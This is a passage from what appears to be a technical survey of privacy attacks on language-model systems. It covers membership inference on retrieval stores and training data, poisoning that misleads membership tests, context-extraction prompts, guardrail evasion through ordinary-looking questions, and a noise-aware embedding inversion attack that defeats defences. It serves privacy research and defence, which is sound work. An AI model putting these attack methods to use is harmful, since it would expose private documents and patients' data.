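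| NewsQA, Pythia 1.4B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 36.3% | 7.9% |

The AUC was lower when the attacker had a paraphrase, often by a wide margin. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the attack found more members with a paraphrase in five of the six cases. Less accurate text should not help an attacker, so these rates are probably very noisy. For NewsQA, a 1% rate allows fewer than six false positives.

The reference-model attack found 9% to 32% of members from paraphrases at the same false-positive rate. Paraphrasing weakened attacks that depend on exact wording much more. One older method prompts the model to continue a passage from its first tenth. On NewsQA with Pythia, it found 92.5% of members with the exact text and 5.0% with a paraphrase.

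The answer-only attack was close to chance against a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57 when it used every opening. The reference-model attack still had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.90, so a larger model isn't necessarily safe. Both attacks take many queries, one per word when they use every opening. With only the first tenth of the openings, the answer-only attack found 4% to 20% of members on Gemma 2B.

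No comparable test exists for the attacks on whole documents. Naseh et al., Nguyen et al. and Guan et al. all tried systems that reword the attacker's queries, but the attacker still wrote the questions from an exact copy of the document. Questions about facts should still work fairly well if the document is faithfully paraphrased, but fill-in-the-blank questions that require one exact term may not.

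### Ensemble prompting

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a defence called ensemble prompting. The service retrieves several similar examples and prompts the model separately with each. It then collects the most frequent words from these answers and asks the model to write a final answer from them. If the attacker's passage is in the store, it directly affects only one of the preliminary answers.

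The table compares how well the answer-only attack with exact text works against the undefended service and against one defended with five preliminary answers. Both services run Gemma 2B.

| Store | AUC, undefended | AUC, defended | Members found at 1% false positives, undefended | Members found at 1% false positives, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.87 | 0.57 | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| SQuADShifts | 0.87 | 0.54 | 10.8% | 3.2% |
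| NewsQA | 0.89 | 0.55 | 24.1% | 8.0% |

Two preliminary answers were not enough on NewsQA, where the attack still found 25.9% of members. The results for Pythia are less reliable because all 16 figures for SQuADShifts are identical to those for NewsQA, which looks like a copying error.

The defence seems promising against this one attack, but it needs six calls to the model instead of one because it generates five preliminary answers. Kulkarni and colleagues did not measure how it affects the quality of the service's answers, or test it against an adaptive attacker or the reference-model attack. They recommend countering the reference-model attack by accepting the passage and question in separate fields and refusing requests for one-token outputs.

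### What the model already knew

Naseh and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 could answer 23 of the 30 questions about one medical document without retrieving anything. A test that counts correct answers could easily misclassify such a document as a member of the retrieval database.

The correct baseline for testing whether a document is in a retrieval system is the same system without that document. The model alone is an imperfect baseline because unrelated documents can change its answers. On the COVID collection, Llama answered most questions correctly with no documents but did worse when the system gave it unrelated ones. Kulkarni and colleagues could create the correct baseline in a laboratory, but an outsider can't.

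Nguyen and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by turning retrieval off, which reduced the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.52. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Without retrieval, it makes no difference whether a document is in the store, so the AUC should be close to 0.5 even if the model can answer every question. The control shows that the summaries in the queries don't create the difference between members and non-members, but not how often prior knowledge causes a false alarm.

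Prior knowledge may be less of a problem with private documents than with the public research used in these experiments, because a model is unlikely to have learned a detail like the Mill Lane entrance in training.

### Near-duplicates and failed retrieval

Near-duplicates may be a bigger problem in private stores. In one false alarm that Naseh and colleagues examined, the system retrieved the same similar document for all 30 questions and answered from it. Scores for non-members rose with their similarity to a stored document once cosine similarity passed about 0.9. This happened even though the researchers had removed near-duplicates of the non-members from the collections. The test would probably give more false alarms for a clinic that keeps last year's leaflets. To tell two versions apart, the competitor would have to ask about details that changed between them.

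Failed retrieval makes a stored document look absent, but it was rare in these experiments. Even after the system reworded the queries, 93% of the yes-or-no questions retrieved the right document from the COVID store, and the rates for the other two stores were higher. The exam questions retrieved the right document every time. However, most of the documents were detailed abstracts. A three-line notice might not contain enough detail for five good questions, let alone 28.

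### Refusals and query filters

Refusals help the attacker if the system refuses only when it lacks the information. Nguyen and colleagues gave the system strict instructions to reply "I don't know" unless the retrieved text contained the answer, and to summarise instead of quoting. With Phi-4, the AUC of their attack hardly changed, going from 0.989 to 0.984 on medical documents and from 0.893 to 0.908 on COVID research. A chatbot that refused every question about colonoscopies would reveal nothing about the leaflet, but it couldn't help patients with those questions.

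Filters that look for suspicious queries have trouble telling attacks phrased as ordinary questions from genuine queries. A detector based on a small GPT-4-family model flagged 6% to 26% of the five-query attack's questions and 3% to 15% of genuine ones. Mirabel, a detector that looks for queries unusually similar to a single stored document, flagged 45% to 99% of the attack's questions but also 52% to 88% of genuine ones. The exam questions passed three commercial or open-source guardrails at least 99.7% of the time.

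These detectors judge each query separately. Twenty-eight detailed questions from one user about the same document would be easier to notice as a group, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest monitoring whole sessions. An attacker could respond by spreading the questions over several accounts.

### Presence and contents

In all of these tests, the attacker already has the document's text, or a close paraphrase, and learns only whether the store seems to contain it. That can still be sensitive. For example, if the store covers only patients with one disease, a positive result for a named person's record suggests that the person has the disease. However, a positive result shows only that the system can supply the document's facts, which may come from another file.

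In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to make the system print text they don't have, often by telling it to repeat its context. These prompts are conspicuous, and GPT-4o flagged 93% to 100% of those that Naseh and colleagues tried.

An open question can also reveal a document's contents directly. Someone without the leaflet could ask which entrance to use and be told Mill Lane, but wouldn't know whether the chatbot had made this up. Someone with an old copy could first ask about details that are unlikely to have changed. If the chatbot got those right, its answer about the opening date would be easier to believe.

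## Experiments with known training data

A chatbot can also reveal a document that it learned in training and never retrieves. This is harder to test than leakage from a document store, because the right baseline is again the same system without the document, and removing a document from the training data requires training the model a second time.

### Why training leaves a trace

At each training step, the model predicts every token of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual tokens more probable, which lowers the loss on that text. Training on one discharge letter also makes the model better at predicting other discharge letters. Some of the improvement is specific to the letter, such as better prediction of an unusual dose in it, and only this part is evidence that the letter was in the training data. Later training on other texts can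 undo some of this specific improvement.

The simplest membership score is the raw loss, averaged over the text's T tokens:

L(x) = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

A low raw loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict. One correction subtracts the loss under a reference model, ideally a similar model that didn't train on the text:

L_target(x) − L_reference(x).

Another divides the total loss by Z(x), the text's length in bytes after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

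T × L(x) / Z(x).

Suppose a model was trained on the second of these sentences but not the first, and each sentence has ten tokens. The losses are invented for illustration.

| Sentence | Loss under the model | Loss under the reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please call the ward if you have any questions." | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "Warfarin cut from 5 mg to 3 mg after nosebleed." | 3.4 | 3.7 | −0.3 |

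The stock phrase has the lower raw loss, which suggests that it was the one in the training data. Comparison with the reference model corrects this, because the reference model has the same loss on the stock phrase but a higher loss on the sentence about warfarin. A difference of 0.3 per token over ten tokens means that the model assigns the warfarin sentence e³, or about 20, times the probability that the reference model does.

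Compressed length doesn't help here. If both sentences compress to about 55 bytes, the scores are 0.27 and 0.62, and the stock phrase still looks like the member. Zlib shortens text that repeats itself, but it can't detect common English phrases.

### Members from one period, non-members from another

To evaluate a score, researchers need texts that they know were or weren't in the training data. Many companies don't disclose their data, so early benchmarks inferred membership from dates. WikiMIA, for example, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members.

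A program could separate those two groups without using the model, for instance by flagging any article that mentions 2023 as a non-member. Das and colleagues tested this idea on several published benchmarks. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), the classifiers from Das and colleagues beat the best reported membership tests without access to the models. A high AUC on such a benchmark therefore can't show that a test detects training.

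Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the problem in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* and build a harder version of WikiMIA. Its members are old versions of articles, and its non-members are new versions of the same articles. The table shows the AUC of three scores for LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta.

| Score | Different articles from different periods | Old and new versions of the same articles |
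|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Loss relative to a reference model | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Loss relative to compressed length | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The date difference may not account for the whole drop. Two versions of an article share a lot of text, so a model that learned the old one would also predict much of the new one well. The harder version doesn't remove the problem entirely either, because the new wording may still mention recent events.

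### Designs that remove the flaw

In a same-distribution split, members and non-members come from the same collection and period. Most tests do little better than chance on these splits, but they don't guarantee that the two groups are equally easy to predict. *OLMo-Detect*, a 2026 benchmark that Banaei and colleagues discuss, matches the groups on date, quality and vocabulary. A score based on each text's least probable tokens still reached an average AUC of 0.66 there. When Banaei and colleagues also matched the texts on difficulty, the same kind of score reached only 0.53, although they tested a different set of models.

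Researchers can also plant text in the training data, such as invented sentences or hidden marks. If they choose each planted sentence at random from a list of similar ones, the unused sentences are ideal non-members. The weakness is that models may memorise invented sentences more easily than ordinary documents.

With random inclusion, researchers avoid this by using real documents and choosing at random which ones go into the training data. On average, any difference between the included and excluded documents must then come from training. The researchers have to control the training run, which is expensive for a large model.

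### The OLMo 2 experiment

In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues applied random inclusion to OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the model's training data, recipe and intermediate copies. OLMo 2 is trained on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a second stage. The researchers repeated the second stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the 4,096-token chunks with their own documents. The control was the institute's original model, which was nearly identical but had not been trained on those documents.

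The documents were mainly research papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The researchers arranged them in 7,814 pairs, matched on source, length and how difficult they were for the model before the stage began. They then chose one document from each pair at random to include in the training data. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document appeared in the training data once. For these pairs, the researchers had searched all the earlier training data and removed any document that shared a passage of 40 words or more with it.

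For each document d they calculated a gain, which is positive if the new run found the document easier than the control did:

G(d) = L_control(d) − L_new(d).

Across the pairs, the included document's gain exceeded that of its left-out partner by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, so including a document once made its tokens about 2% more probable on average. The included document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs.

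However, the trace rarely identifies a single document. The table shows how the results depend on the reference. Its last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect training on a whole collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Reference model | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, raw loss | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not given |
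| None, loss relative to compressed length | 0.517 | 1.2% | Not given |
| The model before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| A run with the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The exact control | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Outsiders can't obtain the exact control, but the run with the data in another order worked almost as well. However, that run used the institute's own data mixture, and an outsider who had to guess the mixture would probably do worse. For most commercial models, the best control available may be an older version, and the older OLMo model hardly helped with single documents.

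Even the exact control found only 3.8% of members, partly because the new documents also changed the model's loss on documents it had never seen. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers. ArXiv papers left out of the training data gained 0.042 nats per token on average, nearly twice the 0.023 from including a particular paper. StackExchange posts gained about 0.007 if left out and 0.032 if included, so a typical excluded paper scored higher than a typical included post.

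Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised the share of training documents found from 3.8% to 16.5%. The share was 52% for StackExchange posts but only 5.5% for full arXiv papers. When the researchers also divided each document's score by an estimate of its random variation from token to token, the overall share rose to 31.4%. Setting separate thresholds requires similar documents known not to be in the training data.

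They then tried to identify individual members while keeping non-members to about 5% of those named. With equal numbers of members and non-members, they identified none of the 4,832 members using the plain difference in loss, and about 54 using the version adjusted for variation. When 5% or fewer of the candidates were members, they identified practically none with the adjusted version.

Short, formulaic texts were the easiest to detect, so a hospital discharge letter might be more exposed than a research paper. But an outsider would need a near-copy of the hospital's model that wasn't trained on the letter, and similar letters that weren't in the training data. The hospital itself could obtain both, so it would be much better placed to run the test.

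A claim about a collection is easier to support than a claim about one document because random variation averages out. When the researchers compared the mean scores of 20 members and 20 non-members, the AUC was 0.990. The method works only when the groups are comparable. When they compared 13 arXiv papers that weren't in the training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers wouldn't correct the error, because the difference between the two kinds of document doesn't average out.

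### Repetition and later training

For arXiv papers, the effect of inclusion grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies in the training data | Effect, nats per token | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

With 32 copies, the effect was 0.726. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough, because each comes from about 100 pairs and depends on the one or two highest-scoring non-members. The pattern is still clear enough to matter for the hospital, because a case summary copied into eight letters is far easier to detect than one that occurs once. Most of the repeated text in its letters would be standard wording, though, which isn't private.

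Banaei and colleagues also measured the trace during training, using 24 saved versions of the model. Documents included in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates had an initial effect of 0.084, but only 21% of this remained at the end. Documents included after update 20,000 started at 0.022 and kept 82%. Both groups ended at about 0.018, so the finished model alone shows no sign of forgetting.

The two groups ended up level because the training program made smaller and smaller adjustments as the stage went on. Early documents left a stronger trace, but it had more time to fade. A different training schedule could favour early or late documents.

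Developers usually train a model further to turn it into a chatbot. The researchers applied the institute's full recipe to both the new model and the control. The recipe starts with example answers, then uses pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for correct answers. The average effect fell to 70% of its earlier value after the first step, then recovered to about 90% and stayed there.

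Individual documents nevertheless became harder to detect. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697 overall, and from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts. The effects for individual pairs before and after this training correlated at only 0.32, so a document that had stood out often no longer did.

The experiment covers one small model and one stage of its training. Every inserted document also began at the start of a chunk, which may have made detection easier. For papers included in the training data as LaTeX source, the trace was only about a third as strong when the researchers tested the PDF text instead. An outsider who has a document in a different format from the training copy could therefore miss much of the evidence.

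### What many reference models add

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, replaced the single close reference with a large number of looser ones. They used the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which trains some reference models with a given text and others without it. This gives two distributions of scores, and the membership score is the ratio

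p(score | text included) / p(score | text left out).

The researchers trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web pages from a public collection. They trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of pages, so they knew which pages were in its training data. In the main tests, each model trained on its pages once, and the attack used 128 reference models.

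The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across seven model sizes. In a test on one size, doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so a shortage of reference models doesn't explain the weak results. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to attack. The 85-million-parameter model had the highest AUC, and the billion-parameter model scored 0.553.

These results are lower than the 0.767 from the OLMo 2 experiment, despite many more references. One likely reason is that two random halves of the same pool share only about half their pages, whereas the OLMo control differed from the tested model in 0.2% of the chunks. The OLMo documents also appeared near the end of training, and Hayes and colleagues found that later examples tend to be easier to detect. Repetition made detection easier in both studies. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice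 on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

LiRA's most confident membership predictions may also be unreliable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the highest-scoring examples change from run to run, although the overall ranking remains informative. When members were rare and developers had taken standard measures against overfitting, the share of flagged examples that were actually members fell well below the near-perfect levels suggested by earlier evaluations. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank examples in an audit, not to identify a few as certain members.

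### Tests that use generated text

Many commercial services return only text, so outsiders can't calculate a loss. Hallinan and colleagues give the model the first half of a document and ask it to write the rest, usually 50 times. For each attempt y, they calculate how much of the true second half s it covers:

coverage = (words of s inside a run of at least L words that also occurs in y) / (words in s).

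A high coverage in one attempt, or on average, suggests that the document was in the training data.

The method worked well on a benchmark of book excerpts, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.91 for three versions of GPT-3.5. But the members were famous books that the researchers presumed were in the training data, and the non-members were books published after 2023. On a Wikipedia benchmark that used different articles from different periods, the AUC was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. On a harder benchmark that used two versions of the same articles, it fell to 0.57 and 0.55.

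Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o are better protected, but the evidence depends on the benchmark. GPT-4o scored lower than all three GPT-3.5 models on the harder benchmark and well above them on the one with different articles.

The experiments also covered data used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. For the Tülu models, coverage reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85, and raw loss reached 0.77 to 0.92. The members and non-members came from different datasets, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the datasets. Loss relative to a reference model reached only 0.54 to 0.68. These lower scores would make sense if much of the apparent evidence came from easier text, but the smaller reference models may also have been trained on some of the same data, which would hide real evidence.

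In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to reproduce the candidate texts, which requires access to the model's weights. They give the copy the opening of each candidate, have it generate several continuations, and reward those that resemble the true ending or one of several endings taken from other candidates. They expected this training to help more with texts the model had already learned, so they score each candidate by how closely the copy's continuations after training match the true ending.

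The table compares the stronger version of this method, by AUC, with sampling text from the unchanged model and with the best loss-based score.

| Members and non-members | Active reconstruction | Sampling only | Best loss-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older famous books and books from after 2023 | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.633 |
| Earlier and later arXiv papers | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.711 |
| Competition problems from 2021–2024 and from 2025 | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.783 |
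| Olympiad problems, split at random | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 |

The first three comparisons have the date flaw. On the random split, active reconstruction did no better than comparing the model's loss with a reference model's, but it didn't need a reference model. Its advantage was clearer when the tester had only paraphrases of the problems (AUC 0.685 versus 0.601).

The method's highest score, 0.984, comes from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The members were DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the non-members were solutions to the same problems by Google's Gemini. A model trained this way would probably imitate DeepSeek-R1's style on any problem, so the test may have detected which model wrote a solution rather than whether that solution was in the training data. Yin et al. and Hallinan et al. both use AUC as their main measure, which doesn't show how many members either method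 could find while wrongly flagging few non-members.

If a model writes out a long private passage, the text is already disclosed and no membership test is needed. Yin and colleagues cite *Extracting books from production language models*, a 2026 paper by Ahmed and colleagues, among the evidence that models still reproduce memorised text after the training that turns them into chatbots. A long passage with unusual details is very unlikely to match a document by coincidence, although the model may have learned it from a quotation rather than the original. Failure to extract a text is only weak evidence that it was absent from the training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well a membership test detected it.

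### Poisoned training data

Someone who can add text to the training data can mislead a membership test. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who honestly collects text from the internet, where an attacker has planted misleading material. An author might plant such material to make it look as though the developer had trained on a novel that wasn't in the data.

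The attack exploits the need to define membership. Under exact matching, a copy with one changed word isn't a member, but training on it makes the original more probable. Looser definitions also count texts that share a run of words with the original or have a similar embedding. The attacker can look for text just outside the definition that has the same effect on the test. To hide a real member, the attacker replaces it with a text that meets the definition but leaves hardly any trace of the original.

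The researchers prove that better tests are more vulnerable to this. Let A be a test's average score for a text when it is a member minus its average score when it isn't. Then

A_clean + A_poisoned ≤ δ,

where δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the effect of the texts they stand in for. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero, and a test that normally separates the groups by 0.3 must have a separation of −0.3 or lower on poisoned data. It then rates non-members above members.

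The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model, on 100,000 ordinary texts and 500 texts whose membership they wanted to test. They held back another 500 as non-members. To mislead the tests, they planted one text for each member and ten for each non-member. The AUC of the reference-based test fell from 0.647 to 0.089 when membership was defined as sharing a run of seven tokens, and from 0.632 to 0.281 when it was defined by similar embeddings.

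Tests on whole collections also failed. Under the seven-token definition, the p-value for real members rose from 0.007 to 0.999, and the p-value for non-members fell from 0.952 to less than 0.001.

The most extreme result, an AUC of 0.022 under exact matching, is also the least troubling for privacy. The planted texts can be near-copies of the supposed non-member, so the test may be right that the model learned the information and wrong only about the exact wording. Whether the model was trained on the exact wording could decide a copyright case, but it would matter little to a patient whose information the model had learned.

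Mangaokar and colleagues didn't test poisoning during a model's initial training, where the planted texts would be a much smaller part of the data. Their results are good evidence that a membership test alone shouldn't settle a dispute if the accuser could have influenced the training data.

### What encoders reveal about their own training data

An encoder returns a vector instead of probabilities, so a tester has to look for traces of training in the vectors. These traces are a separate risk from embedding inversion, and they would matter to the hospital if it trained an encoder on its letters and let outsiders use it.

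Song and Raghunathan tested for traces of training data in embeddings in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020). They trained sentence encoders on half of a collection of 14,000 books to give sentences from the same context similar vectors. Two neighbouring sentences from a training book should therefore have more similar vectors than two from an unseen book.

The difference was small, with an advantage over guessing below 0.1 for a pair of sentences. Averaging the similarities over a whole book, and tuning the measure on books already known to be in or out of the training data, raised the advantage to 0.3 for books with unusual sentences. An advantage of 0.3 means being right 65% of the time when half the books are in the training data.

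They found a similar pattern for older models that give each word a fixed vector. The advantage was below 0.1 for runs of text centred on a common word and about 0.3 for those centred on a rare one. In *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond* (2021), Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues found that the leak persisted when developers used such vectors inside a program that classified or generated text, even if outsiders couldn't see the vectors.

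Both studies predate today's text encoders. The largest recent study in this section, *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (Öztürk and Marcel, 2026), concerns face recognition. Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 models that turn photos into vectors and place photos of the same person close together. They expected a person's photos to cluster more tightly if that person was in the training data, and measured tightness partly by the average cosine similarity between photos of the same person.

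Members and non-members came from the same photo collection so that the groups would not be mismatched. After the longest training, the best single measure had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 when the training data covered 1,000 people, but only 0.64 to 0.73 when it covered 100,000. Combining four measures raised the range for 100,000 people to between 0.68 and 0.80.

The leak looked larger when non-members came from other collections. Öztürk and Marcel estimate that photos taken from the side could raise the AUC by 0.26 from a true value of about 0.71. That increase is larger than the whole effect of training, which was 0.21 above chance. Using non-members from other collections is the same mistake as comparing old Wikipedia articles with new ones.

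Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, studied models that give matching text and images, or text and sound, similar vectors. Their method tests whether a named person's photo or voice was in the training data, using only the name or a written description. It starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to produce an artificial image or sound whose vector is as close as possible to the text's vector. If the person's photo or voice was in the training data, the result should match the text better and vary less between attempts. The tester compares the results with those for meaningless strings.

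The models were trained on photos of 100 celebrities, with another 100 as non-members. The text-only test was right 90% to 95% of the time for one type of image network, but only 68% to 69% of the time for another, the vision transformer. With one photo per person, the test's precision and recall for the vision transformer imply a false-positive rate of about 26%, which is far too high to justify accusing anyone. The test also needs the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the vector, and ordinary commercial services don't provide them.

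Having 75 photos of each person instead of one made little difference to the results, which is surprising because repetition strongly increased the evidence in OLMo 2. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that one photo is enough to leave a detectable trace. It could also mean that the test partly detected some other difference between the two groups of celebrities.

These results are only indirect evidence about text encoders. Text encoders also learn to place related items close together, so a question and its answer from the training data might have unusually similar vectors. But commercial text encoders usually train on far more than 100,000 pairs, and the face-recognition results suggest that this trace of training would be weaker at that scale. The clearest traces in the face-recognition models came from small training sets and long training, so an encoder that a hospital fine-tuned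 repeatedly on a few thousand letters could reveal much more about its training data.

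## Tests of defences

A useful test of a defence reports how much information still leaks, how much the defence reduces the system's usefulness or speed, and whether the attacker changed the method in response. Many published tests leave out the last of these. Researchers run an attack built for undefended systems, find that it does much worse against the defended one, and conclude that the defence works.

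### Noise added to embeddings

Vec2Text's creators also proposed a defence against it: adding a small random number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, to each number in a vector. According to Seputis and colleagues, the original tests covered 15 search collections and values of σ from 0.001 to 1. Their replication used five of these collections, with 1,000 documents for the attack and 1,000 queries for the search in each. It confirmed that σ = 0.01 gave the best trade-off between resisting the attack and preserving search quality.

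Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) give figures for SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*. They cut each document to 32 tokens and ran the standard Vec2Text model on 100 vectors from the open encoder GTR. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words. The retrieval score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank higher in the first ten results.

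| Noise, σ | BLEU of reconstruction | ROUGE-1 of reconstruction | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 93.5 | 0.243 |
| 0.001 | 55.0 | 84.7 | 0.242 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 36.3 | 0.230 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 22.0 | 0.206 |

At σ = 0.01, reconstruction nearly collapses and retrieval gets about 5% worse. The retrieval scores come from only 100 queries, so small differences are uncertain.

The attacker in that test had a model trained on clean vectors. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, from August 2026, the attacker's model is trained for the noise. This attacker can send texts to the encoder but gets only noisy vectors back. By sending the same text ten times and measuring how much the returned vectors vary, the attacker can estimate the noise level σ to within about 1%.

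Retraining Vec2Text on noisy vectors helps only a little, because the method subtracts the vector of its current guess from the stolen vector. Both vectors now contain noise, so the difference contains the noise of both. For vectors of 768 numbers with σ = 0.01, the noise has a length of about 0.28 in each vector and about 0.39 in the difference. As the guess gets closer to the true text, noise makes up more of the difference.

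The researchers therefore train a denoiser first. Normally this requires clean vectors as targets, but a result from statistics called Stein's unbiased risk estimate makes them unnecessary when the noise is Gaussian and its size is known. The training minimises

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²,

where y is the noisy vector, h(y) the denoiser's output and d the number of dimensions. The divergence, div h(y), measures how strongly each output number follows the matching input number. On average, this expression equals the squared distance between the output and the clean vector, which the attacker never sees. A denoiser that returned its input unchanged would have a first term of zero and a divergence of d. The total would then be dσ², which is exactly the noise it failed to remove.

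The attacker then trains Vec2Text on the denoised vectors and denoises both sides of the comparison at every correction step. The researchers trained on up to 7 million texts and evaluated reconstructions of at most 32 tokens. The table shows BLEU scores for two encoders at σ = 0.01.

| Attack | GTR | GTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Vec2Text, no noise | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Ordinary Vec2Text, noisy vectors | 13.5 | 8.5 |
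| Vec2Text retrained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Vec2Text retrained on denoised vectors | 36.2 | 26.9 |
| Denoiser and Vec2Text trained together | 48.8 | 31.5 |

The full method recovers 78% of the clean BLEU score for GTR and 72% for GTE. It also works on unfamiliar kinds of text. On medical exam questions, the score was 48.7, compared with 66.9 without noise.

Before joint training, the denoiser reduced the squared error by only 29% for GTR and 24% for GTE. Vec2Text could evidently reconstruct text from noisy vectors if it had been trained on similar ones. Stronger noise also protected the text less than the earlier tests suggest. With a model trained at σ = 0.01, doubling the noise to 0.02 lowered the reconstruction score from 48.8 to 39.7, and the same amount of noise reduced the retrieval score in the SciFact test by 15%.

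A real attacker could probably do better than the paper's attack. If the encoder draws new noise for each request, the attacker can embed every training text 100 times and average the results, which cuts the noise to a tenth. The paper mentions this method but doesn't use it. A hospital that used a public encoder and added the noise itself would be easier to attack, because the attacker could make as many pairs of clean and noisy vectors as needed. Gaussian noise at the recommended level is therefore weak protection for short texts.

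### Rounding the numbers

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits, which saves space but also removes some detail through rounding. Seputis and colleagues rounded GTR vectors to 8 bits per number in two slightly different ways and got nearly identical results. This table gives the figures for the version that scales each vector by its largest value.

| Collection | BLEU, full precision | BLEU, 8 bits | Retrieval score, full precision | Retrieval score, 8 bits |
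|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 59.1 | 19.0 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| FiQA | 38.5 | 16.0 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| NFCorpus | 63.1 | 20.7 | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| Quora | 35.9 | 27.3 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| SciFact | 56.6 | 24.2 | 0.261 | 0.256 |

On ArguAna, a collection of arguments and counterarguments, rounding the vectors cut BLEU by two thirds and didn't change retrieval. But the team used the published Vec2Text weights and didn't retrain the model on rounded vectors. They say an attacker who knew about the rounding might recover some of the lost detail.

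Retraining an attack should be easier against rounding than against noise. Rounding always gives the same result for the same vector, so an attacker can round the embeddings of any number of training texts in the same way, and Vec2Text can compare two vectors that have both been rounded. At 8 bits per number, a vector can still hold more than ten times as much information as a 32-token text needs.

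The size of the drop is puzzling. If the largest number in a vector is 0.2, the rounding steps are about 0.0016 wide and the typical error is about 0.0005. That error is half the size of the weakest noise in the SciFact test, and that noise left a BLEU score of 55. *Ghost Vectors* found that rounding to 8 bits barely protected Wikipedia texts. The two studies used different texts and metrics, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they are a good reason not to treat 8-bit storage as a privacy measure.

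### Storing vectors of questions instead of documents

In September 2026, Feng and colleagues proposed keeping each document's own vector out of the database. Instead, a language model with 32 billion parameters writes ten short queries, called shadow queries, that the document could answer. The system embeds these queries, stores their vectors in random order among those of other documents, and keeps a list of which vector belongs to which document. When a nurse asks about a patient's blood thinner, her question matches a stored query about blood thinners, and the system uses the list to find the document.

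The tests covered ten collections, each with 100 search queries and about 3,200 to 10,000 documents. All documents were again cut to 32 tokens. Standard Vec2Text had an average ROUGE-1 score of 91 against undefended vectors, 40 against vectors with noise of σ = 0.01, and 27 against shadow queries.

The retrieval score fell by 0.016 on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.075 on ArguAna to a gain of 0.038 on SciFact. With full-length SciFact documents, the score rose from 0.592 to 0.649. The database has to hold ten times as many vectors, and the language model has to process every document once.

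Feng and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the method and has the same language model. This attacker takes one stolen vector, assumes that the nine most similar vectors belong to the same document, inverts all ten, and asks the language model to write the document they came from. The average ROUGE-1 rose to 34, with a range of 21 to 45 across collections.

These scores make the defence look better than it is. A shadow query is a small part of its document, so the average ROUGE-1 between them is only about 28, and an attacker who reconstructed one query perfectly would score about the same. The standard attack's score of 27 is therefore consistent with Vec2Text recovering the queries almost in full, which is plausible because it works best on short texts.

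Privacy depends on what the queries reveal. One of the paper's example queries, whether overexpression of a particular gene reduces tumour burden in multiple myeloma, is close to the abstract's main finding. Across the collections, the ten queries together contained 48% to 80% of the document's tokens. A good shadow query for a discharge letter would have to mention the drug or the diagnosis, since that is what staff search for, so the defence hides the letter's wording much better than its subject.

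The defence's effectiveness also depends on where the hospital keeps the list that links vectors to documents. The adaptive attacker had to guess which vectors belonged together, but a thief who copied the list along with the vectors could look this up.

### What encrypted vector search leaves visible

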